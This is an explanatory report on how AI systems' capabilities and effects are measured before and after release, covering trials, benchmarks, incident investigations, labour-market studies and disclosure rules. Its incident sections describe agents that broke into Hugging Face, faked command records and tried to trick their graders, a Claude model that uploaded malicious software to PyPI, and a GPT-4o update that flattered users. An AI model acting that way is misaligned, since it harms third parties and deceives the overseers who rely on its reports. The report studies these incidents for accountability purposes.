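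As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, so the trial loses its comparison group. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks.

The 19% slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement of their own speed still matters, because companies often measure AI's benefits by asking the people who use it. Anthropic staff with access to its most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an account of a METR investigation published in November 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. He inferred that coding agents had more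 than doubled researchers' output. His inference assumes the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Both figures could be right, since Kwa's is a minimum and covers an earlier period, but neither comes from a comparison with people who worked without AI.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that chatbots could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Chatbots do well on written tests of virology, but laboratory work also requires manual skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots' knowledge helps novices do laboratory work.

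In summer 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that represent steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned half to use the internet without AI and half to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which ran without the usual safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

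With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The researchers therefore combined the results of all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also tended to get further, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

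Novices seem to gain much more on tasks they can do entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences for one of the tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check this.

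Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The models they tested are now well over a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of the errors that held people back, so the upper limit of 2.6 doesn't apply to newer models. Policymakers who want a current figure need a new, larger trial, because the original had too few successes.

### Forecasts that new models overtook

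Subject-matter experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the novices with AI to succeed, five times the actual share. Forecasters have more often underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise.

METR summarises a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. The length of a task is the time that a skilled person needs for it. METR runs each model on a large set of software tasks and fits a curve of the form

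p = σ(β·ln(h/t)).

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function as in a linear probe. If t equals h, p is 50%. With β = 1, a model with a horizon of four hours would succeed at 80% of one-hour tasks.

In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February and now puts its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and raised it to over 100 hours.

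The outcome so far is closer to Cotra's first forecast. METR's November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* puts the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours. But METR used new, harder tasks for that figure, and Cotra was forecasting for tasks like the old ones, so the figure and her forecast are not strictly comparable.

Her calculations depend heavily on the choice of trend. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three and a half months in 2025. A five-hour horizon would grow to 16 hours after a year at the slower rate and 54 hours at the faster one.

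The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had similar trouble with hacking tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task that models could complete was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and adds that such a curve is not a prediction.

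METR's investigation of Anthropic found that the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### Tests that run out of difficulty

A time horizon is easy to estimate when a model succeeds at some tasks and fails at others. If it succeeds at nearly all of them, the data show only that its horizon is long. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

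Adding longer tasks is slow and expensive. METR would have to pay a skilled person for two and a half weeks to time a 100-hour task, and would need more than one person to get a reliable average. When METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the results. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 with the new set, although the model had not changed.

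Cotra doubts that the measure makes sense for very long tasks. A team can split a month of programming into parts and work on them at the same time, so a month-long task may not be much harder than a collection of shorter ones.

AISI kept its older tasks usable by limiting how much text a model could process on each one. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models, but the results understate what an attacker could do by letting a model process more text.

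AISI also spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to stay hard for some time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. These results show that the newer models are better, but not how much harder a network they could break into.

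They also don't show how the models would perform against a real company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' security features was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI regards the results as a minimum, because it did not try larger budgets, better tools or human help, any of which could have improved them.

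Rapidly rising test scores can also overstate what AI does at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that AI completes much shorter tasks at those companies than METR's trend implies, and that the gap is growing. METR cautions that its tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a program that can check the result. AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

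METR also compares the models it tests with people who are new to the code, such as newly hired programmers. This may help explain the slowdown in its 2025 trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about one hour, the tasks took two hours on average, and the programmers knew their code far better than a newcomer would.

### Why nobody can test every setting in advance

In the Oxford trial, each chatbot had about 60 responses per scenario, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. To get the same precision for each of 100 medical conditions in ten languages, researchers would need 60,000 responses for every model, and a new set whenever the developer replaced it.

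Testers could skip most of these combinations if they knew which differences mattered, but they lack the causal theory that Stanovsky and colleagues say regulators need. Other settings don't exist yet when the developer runs its tests. A clinic may later build its own product on the model, or doctors may change the recommended treatment.

Using a system can also change the setting in which it is used. If a sepsis alert leads doctors to give antibiotics early, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the hospital will then record the alert as false. METR's programmers took on different tasks once they had AI agents, so the work METR set out to measure had changed.

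### Where tests have predicted use well

Test results have held up better where the system gets the same kind of input in use as in testing, and trained people act on its output. Tests on stored mammograms had suggested that AI could reduce the work of breast cancer screening without missing more cancers. Kristina Lång and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with more than 80,000 women in Sweden, in which AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. In 2023 they reported that screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

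Independent tests of related skills have also agreed with each other. AISI's doubling time for hacking tasks was 4.7 months, close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software results. This makes it less likely that the rapid progress is an artefact of one set of tasks, though both sets are tidier than real work. Agents that work alone also avoid the step where the Oxford participants lost so much accuracy, because no user has to describe the problem or choose among the answers.

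Before showing nurses any alerts, a hospital can check a prediction model fairly cheaply by running it in the background for several weeks and comparing its scores with what happens to the patients. About 7% of the stays in the Michigan study involved sepsis. At that rate, 1,400 stays would include about 100 cases, enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.63 from the 0.76 or more that Epic had reported.

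## Observation after release: incidents and effects on society

Once millions of people use a model, they make far more kinds of request than any test includes, and some failures that testers missed appear within days. Because this evidence comes from real use, nobody has to guess whether it applies there. But it covers only the failures that somebody notices, and a record of what a model did doesn't show why the model did it or what would have happened without the model.

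### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

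According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), results from the company's standard tests of the model's behaviour and of skills such as mathematics and coding generally looked good before the release. Users also seemed to like the update in an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version while the rest keep the old one. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about flattery. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and the company had published guidelines instructing its models to avoid it. OpenAI released the update, giving more weight to the test results and users' response than to the few testers' concerns.

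The A/B test was badly suited to finding this fault because it was based partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on the same kind of ratings. OpenAI thinks this new reward weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice has improved. A better test would have measured something flattery cannot raise, such as how often the model corrects a user who is wrong.

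OpenAI also found that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have caused the problem. Ten changes, for example, can be combined in 1,023 ways, and testing each one alone covers only ten of them.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune he found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over such behaviour even when the evidence is only people's impressions. In its account, OpenAI does not estimate how many users acted on bad advice during those few days, which it would have had to find out by asking them what they did next.

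### Reconstructing a break-in from logs

Incidents can also happen while a developer is testing a model. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

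They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 agents found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

The written reasoning helped explain why. Many agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to trick the program that scored them. They expected this program to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating, though OpenAI had not set it up to do so. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked. Without the reasoning, an investigator might well have concluded that they were trying to steal the answers.

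The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records of commands. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only fakes that were small and obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why.

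Most transcripts were too long for people to read, often running to millions of tokens. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. These agents were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. A third summarised an attacker's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the attacking agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deceptive. But METR says the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

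The investigators' findings changed as they got more access. They at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of the agents' project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Several important questions were outside the agreed scope, including how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation covering such questions could take weeks or months.

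### Replaying an incident

A developer that still has the model can do more than read logs. It can restart the model at any point in the incident and change its input. METR could not do this at OpenAI, which had shut down the research model behind most of the attack. Anthropic did it for a September 2026 assessment of incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

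Anthropic's first search did not find all the incidents. In July the company reported three, after searching 141,006 test runs. That search had missed a set of transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident among them in August while preparing material for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review turned up nothing else as serious.

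Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it wrote that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It based this on the models' written reasoning, and now says that evidence did not justify such a strong claim. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most programmers install Python packages, and repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

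The researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment about only around 1% of them. The researchers then replayed the moment just before the model committed to the upload. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that it was connected to a live public system stopped it from uploading the package as planned.

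These replays are strong evidence that the model's stated belief did not drive its actions. They are weaker evidence about what did, because the researchers replayed only a few steps and the model may partly have been continuing what it had already started. Anthropic calls the problem biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no single cause in training.

Replays also show that a single incident reveals little about a model's usual behaviour. Another Claude model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real, but in most replays from that incident it continued.

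### What usage data can and cannot show

Developers also study ordinary conversations in bulk. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) describes a way to do this without staff reading individual chats. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few users, and a model describes each remaining group. Analysts see only these descriptions and the size of each group. They can discover uses that nobody thought to look for, but discarding small groups to protect privacy also removes very rare uses, which may include serious harms.

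Such data show what people discuss, but not what happens to them afterwards. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. The chatbot's replies in such conversations therefore matter a great deal, but the estimate does not show whether talking to it made those people safer or put them in more danger.

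Outsiders rely more on incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, which collects mainly press reports of harm. These reports can show that a kind of failure happens and may alert other developers to it. They are a poor basis for estimating how often the failure happens, because nobody knows how many times people used the systems. Fifty reports would mean 1 failure in 20,000 uses if people had used the systems a million times, but 1 in 20 million if they had used them a billion times. A rise in reports may only mean that more people use AI or that more journalists write about it.

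Many harms also go unreported. Someone who gets bad medical advice may never learn that it was bad, and someone rejected by a hiring program may not know that a program was involved. If two databases collect reports independently, researchers can estimate how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one lists 100 incidents and the other 80, and 20 appear in both. The second database contains 20% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, there were about 400, and 240 are in neither database. But databases that draw on the same newspapers will overlap more than independent ones, which makes this estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out harms that no one could have recognised, and legal duties to report incidents don't help with those.

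When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run copies on their own computers, and the developer gets no logs of that use. It also cannot withdraw those copies in the way that OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update.

### Young people's jobs in three countries

No log of conversations could show whether AI is making it harder for young people to find work. Economists instead compare occupations by their *exposure* to AI, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do or help with. If AI is reducing the number of jobs, exposed occupations should do worse than others. The usual measure is

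G = (change in exposed jobs) − (change in less exposed jobs).

G equals the effect of AI only if both kinds of job would have changed equally without AI and AI had no effect on the less exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from the US company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations mainly by GPT-4's ratings of how far language models could take over their tasks. According to ChannelNews' *28,3% de CDI en moins pour les jeunes entre 2022 et 2026*, the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris used government records of people starting and leaving jobs, and had a language model assess the skills used in more than 1,500 occupations. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, Statistics Canada used its regular labour force surveys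 and also considered whether AI was likely to assist workers or replace them. All three studies took late 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, as their starting point.

| Country and ages | What the study measured | Exposed jobs | Less exposed jobs | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 22–25 | Number employed, to June 2026 | −11% | +10% | −21 points |
| France, 21–29 | Permanent hires, to March 2026 | −28.3% | −7.5% | −20.8 points |
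| Canada, 15–29 | Hiring rate, to August 2026 | 3.2% to 3.0% | 4.0% to 3.3% | +0.5 points |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the US gap at 19%, because 0.89 is 19% less than 1.10. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers. In Canada, hiring of young people fell more in jobs that AI is less likely to affect.

The US and French figures measure different things, although they are almost the same. In France, the number of young people leaving permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed, according to Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés*. The gap in the number employed must therefore be smaller than the gap in hiring.

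Differences in the age groups studied may explain part of the gap between the US and Canadian results. In the US data, the most exposed fifth of occupations did 18 points worse than the least exposed fifth among workers aged 22 to 25, but only about 5 points worse among those aged 26 to 30. Statistics Canada's group includes those older workers, as well as teenagers, few of whom apply for jobs as programmers or accountants.

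The less exposed jobs also differed between the two countries. They grew in the US payroll data, while their hiring rate fell in Canada. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the Canadian study, says it is hard to separate the effects of AI from those of US tariffs and sharp changes in immigration. If tariffs hit factories harder than offices, they could hide an effect of AI on office jobs. According to Global News' *AI may be killing entry-level jobs, Bank of Canada governor warns*, the governor sees possible early evidence that AI is reducing entry-level jobs in some occupations, but he too finds the effect difficult to isolate.

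Interest rates are another possible cause. US rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT launched. EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, by the economists Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, argues that this is the most plausible explanation for the American pattern. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that are about equally sensitive to interest rates, the 18-point gap hardly changed. The gap also kept widening after rates had stopped rising. Both are good reasons to doubt that interest rates explain most of the gap, although the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and may not fit the recent rise well.

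Adjusting for education makes much more difference. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved from 18 points to 9. When they also accounted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which could be due to chance. It is unclear whether adjusting for education is right. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, part of the 18-point gap is due to that rather than to AI. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

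In the US study, exposed jobs declined relative to others even when measured from before the pandemic boom. They gained 13 points on other jobs by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30, which leaves them about 17 points below their earlier position. In Canada, hiring rates in jobs with a lot of coding had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, so Mehdi thinks that firms may simply have hired too many people. The French study found weaker youth hiring at firms that used AI intensively, but it measured their AI use only in early 2026, long after the difference in hiring had appeared.

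The results also depend on the sample. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the ADP data but 2.2 points in a large US government survey, which could be due to chance. The two sources match closely for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Young people in exposed office jobs have fared badly in the United States, and probably in France, but these studies can't establish how much of this is due to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their study does not estimate a causal effect.

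### Why effects on society are hard to know in advance

AI's effect on employment depends on how firms and workers respond to it as well as on what it can do. AI can replace workers, or it can make them more productive and so increase demand for them. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (French Treasury, DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms still use AI only modestly.

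When people adapt, they also change the group used for comparison. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people. AI eliminates 10 of the exposed jobs, and all 10 people find work in the less exposed occupations. G is then −20 points, although total employment hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened in the United States. The more exposed occupations employed 57% of workers aged 22 to 25, so their 11% decline reduced the age group's employment by about 6%. Growth in the other occupations offset most of that, leaving an overall fall of 1.9%. Nobody knows how much of that growth came from people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs.

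AI also interacts with other changes. According to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés*, the French researchers suggest that remote work led firms to put their procedures into digital documents, which made the work easier to automate. Firms with more remote work later adopted AI faster. If the researchers are right, remote work and AI together caused some of the decline in hiring, and that part cannot be divided neatly between them. AI systems also interact with each other, as they did in the Hugging Face attack. The agents together achieved things that METR thinks a single agent probably could not have. If so, testing one agent at a time would have missed the danger.

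Some effects take years to appear. A firm that uses AI instead of hiring junior accountants may save money this year but have too few senior accountants in the 2030s. By then there may be no unaffected firms to compare it with. Two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees already used generative AI at the start of 2026, according to a Banque de France survey by Genre and Parpais. The remaining third are an imperfect comparison group because they compete with the others for customers and staff.

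### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but people don't yet know which changes it needs. By the time its harms are clear, it is so much a part of economic and social life that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which expected the worst problem to be dust from untarred roads. The evidence dilemma facing AI policymakers is a recent version of the same problem.

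Collingridge advised decision-makers to choose technologies that would let them discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply. He thought better forecasting would not solve the problem, but he did not conclude that control was hopeless. The philosophers Wolfgang Liebert and Jan Schmidt argued in 2010 that the dilemma rests on doubtful assumptions, including that people know almost nothing about a technology's effects early on and can do almost nothing about them later.

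The GPT-4o case supports their criticism. OpenAI had an early warning from its own testers and reversed the update within days, even though hundreds of millions of people used the product. OpenAI erred in deciding which evidence to trust. Audley Genus and Andy Stirling, who reviewed Collingridge's work in 2018, likewise want more attention to who makes such decisions and whom they answer to.

The dilemma is more serious where nobody can undo a release or its effects. A developer cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Nor could it restore the career a graduate would have had if they hadn't failed to find a job in 2024 and gone into another line of work. Collingridge's advice is a good argument for releasing a model through a company's servers before publishing its weights, though it doesn't settle whether the benefits of open weights are worth the loss of control.

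### Staged release and randomised rollout

A developer can limit the damage from surprises by releasing a model to a few people first. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for volunteers to give feedback before a launch. But volunteers may differ from other users. If the developer instead chooses the early users at random, it can both collect their complaints and compare them with the remaining users to measure the model's effects.

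Suppose a company with 500 million users gives a new model to a random 1% of them, and the model causes a medical emergency in 1 in 100,000 users a week. That is 50 extra cases a week among 5 million people. If 1 in 10,000 people have such an emergency each week anyway, this group would have about 500 cases without the new model, give or take 45 by chance. A total of 550 would only just stand out after one week. The company would also need hospital records, which a health service might provide if users consented.

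Random assignment of individuals does not capture effects that spread from one person to another. If half the applicants for a job use AI to write their applications, the other half may lose interviews because of it, and a comparison would count their loss as a benefit of AI. Researchers can reduce this problem by assigning whole towns or firms, but they then need many more people, because people in the same town resemble each other. The effective sample size is roughly

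n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of people, m is the number in each town, and ρ measures how alike people in the same town are, from 0 to 1. With 100 towns of 1,000 people each and a ρ of 0.01, a trial with 100,000 people gives only about as much information as one with 9,100 independent people. It would also fail if people in the comparison towns simply used another company's chatbot.

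Researchers can learn about a product's effects from a staged release even if nobody planned it as an experiment. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared students' answers to health surveys at colleges that already had Facebook with those at colleges that did not yet have it, and found that its arrival had worsened students' mental health. They published this in 2022, when Facebook had almost three billion users.

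## What developers disclose and what regulators can require

Most of what the public knows about an AI system comes from documents that its developer wrote, either by choice or because a law required them. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about what these documents should convey. Some want reasons that the people affected can understand and challenge, while others would accept good evidence that the system is usually right.

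### Reasons or a record of reliability

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists did not work out how it relieves pain until 1971. London adds that theories about why a treatment should work often turn out to be wrong.

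Cardiologists made such a mistake in the 1980s. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often precede sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The explanation was easy to understand and the drugs did suppress the irregular heartbeats, but a randomised trial later found that 63 of 755 patients on two of these drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. London proposes that regulators ask for evidence that an AI system is accurate on a specific task and restrict the system to that task.

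Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed a more general theory, *computational reliabilism*, in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). It holds that a person can be justified in believing a program's result if the program is right most of the time, even if nobody can follow the calculation. Evidence of that reliability can come from checking the program against its design and against measurements, from varying its assumptions, from its past successes and failures, and from expert judgement. For Epic's sepsis model, the past failures would include the two thirds of sepsis patients in the Michigan study for whom it gave no alert. A chatbot has only a short track record of its own, because its developer usually replaces it within months.

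In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to look after their own interests. If a bank refuses a woman a loan, she needs to know which facts counted against her to correct an error or improve her chances next time. Knowing that the bank's program is right about 95% of applicants doesn't help her show that it was wrong about her.

Both arguments work well for the cases they start from. A patient and her doctor both want the correct diagnosis, so a good record may be enough for them. But a bank and a loan applicant have conflicting interests, and good average results could hide an unfair rule.

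An applicant who is refused a loan can learn what would have changed the decision without knowing how the bank's program works. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell pointed out in 2017 that the bank can rerun the program with different figures and tell her, for example, that she would have got the loan with £3,000 more income. This is a claim about the program's behaviour, so anyone who can run the program can check it. The approach works less well for a chatbot's advice, because changing a few words in the question may change the answer for no reason a person would recognise.

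### When "inscrutable" is an excuse

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that people can always understand software at the level of its design and purpose. Somebody chose the training target, the data, the tests and where to use the system, and can give reasons for those choices. Kroll calls it "malpractice" when an organisation uses technology that it cannot adequately control and people suffer as a result.

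The sycophantic version of GPT-4o supports Kroll's argument. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and had given too little weight to its testers' doubts, and people could see both failures without looking inside the model. The argument is weaker for surprises such as ChatGPT's goblins, which came from a reward that seemed reasonable. Kroll also wrote before general-purpose chatbots, whose developers cannot write down everything a good answer requires and test for it.

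Disclosing these choices will not necessarily make anyone answer for them. *Seeing without Knowing* (Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency. Exposing a harmful practice changes nothing if nobody has the power to stop it. A company can also hide an important fact among unimportant ones. This concern applies to system cards, some of which now run to more than 200 pages. A description of a system can also be out of date by the time anyone reads it. Ananny and Crawford want accountability to cover the people and institutions around an algorithm as well as its code.

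### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scores 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main AI models. It uses 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled the information for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public sources. They used AI agents to help with the search and reviewed what the agents found.

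The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, how people use the models, and how that use affects the economy. Most companies published many test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score might reflect memorised answers.

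The average had been 58 in 2024, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the researchers changed the indicators in 2025. Some of the fall may come from this change. But some companies did disclose less, including AI21 Labs, which reported its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into taking part, and companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing the resources behind their models. Business customers may be better able to demand answers.

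The index awards points for disclosure, so a company earns the same point for publishing a bad test result as for a good one. Users cannot tell from the scores which model makes fewer mistakes.

Other research has examined what developers leave out of their documentation. *What's Documented in AI?* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 *model cards*, the short descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most often and those on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Anka Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 release reports from developers with 183 evaluations published after release. The developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside evaluators covered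 these subjects more thoroughly but could not supply facts that only the developer has, such as the source of the training data.

Even a detailed report may not support its conclusion. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development, and found that the evidence did not adequately support what Anthropic concluded. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR had also found in its own research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

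### What a reader of a system card can check

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra contains several of the test results described earlier. To repeat those tests, a reader would need the following:

| Result in the system card | What a reader would need to repeat the test |
|---|---|
| The model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task | Apollo Research's task |
| It showed signs of knowing it was being tested in 41.1% of samples | Apollo's scenarios and the model's full written reasoning |
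| It never attacked a planted target that was off limits | OpenAI's hacking problems, including the planted target |
| It received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol | Private conversations of OpenAI's staff and the program that flagged them |

An ordinary reader has none of these things but can still check whether the conclusions follow from the figures. For example, 17 failures in 10,000 runs give a 95% confidence interval of 0.10% to 0.27% for the true failure rate on that task. The reader can also read the reasons that Apollo, an outside organisation, gave for putting little weight on such low rates.

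OpenAI could publish the hacking problems so that others could repeat the test, but later models might learn them in training. It could instead give them to a few outside testers who agree to keep them secret. Readers would have to trust those testers, but would no longer depend on OpenAI alone.

### Duties in force in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, sets separate rules for general-purpose models and for *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and medical devices. It applies to companies outside the EU that sell there (consolidated text, Osborne Clarke 2026). California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

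| Main duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation and publish a summary of training content | Developers of general-purpose models (EU) | 2 August 2025 |
| Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Large frontier developers (California) | 1 January 2026 |
| State the system's accuracy | Sellers of AI for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending (EU) | 2 December 2027 |
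| State the system's accuracy | Sellers of high-risk AI in products such as medical devices (EU) | 2 August 2028 |

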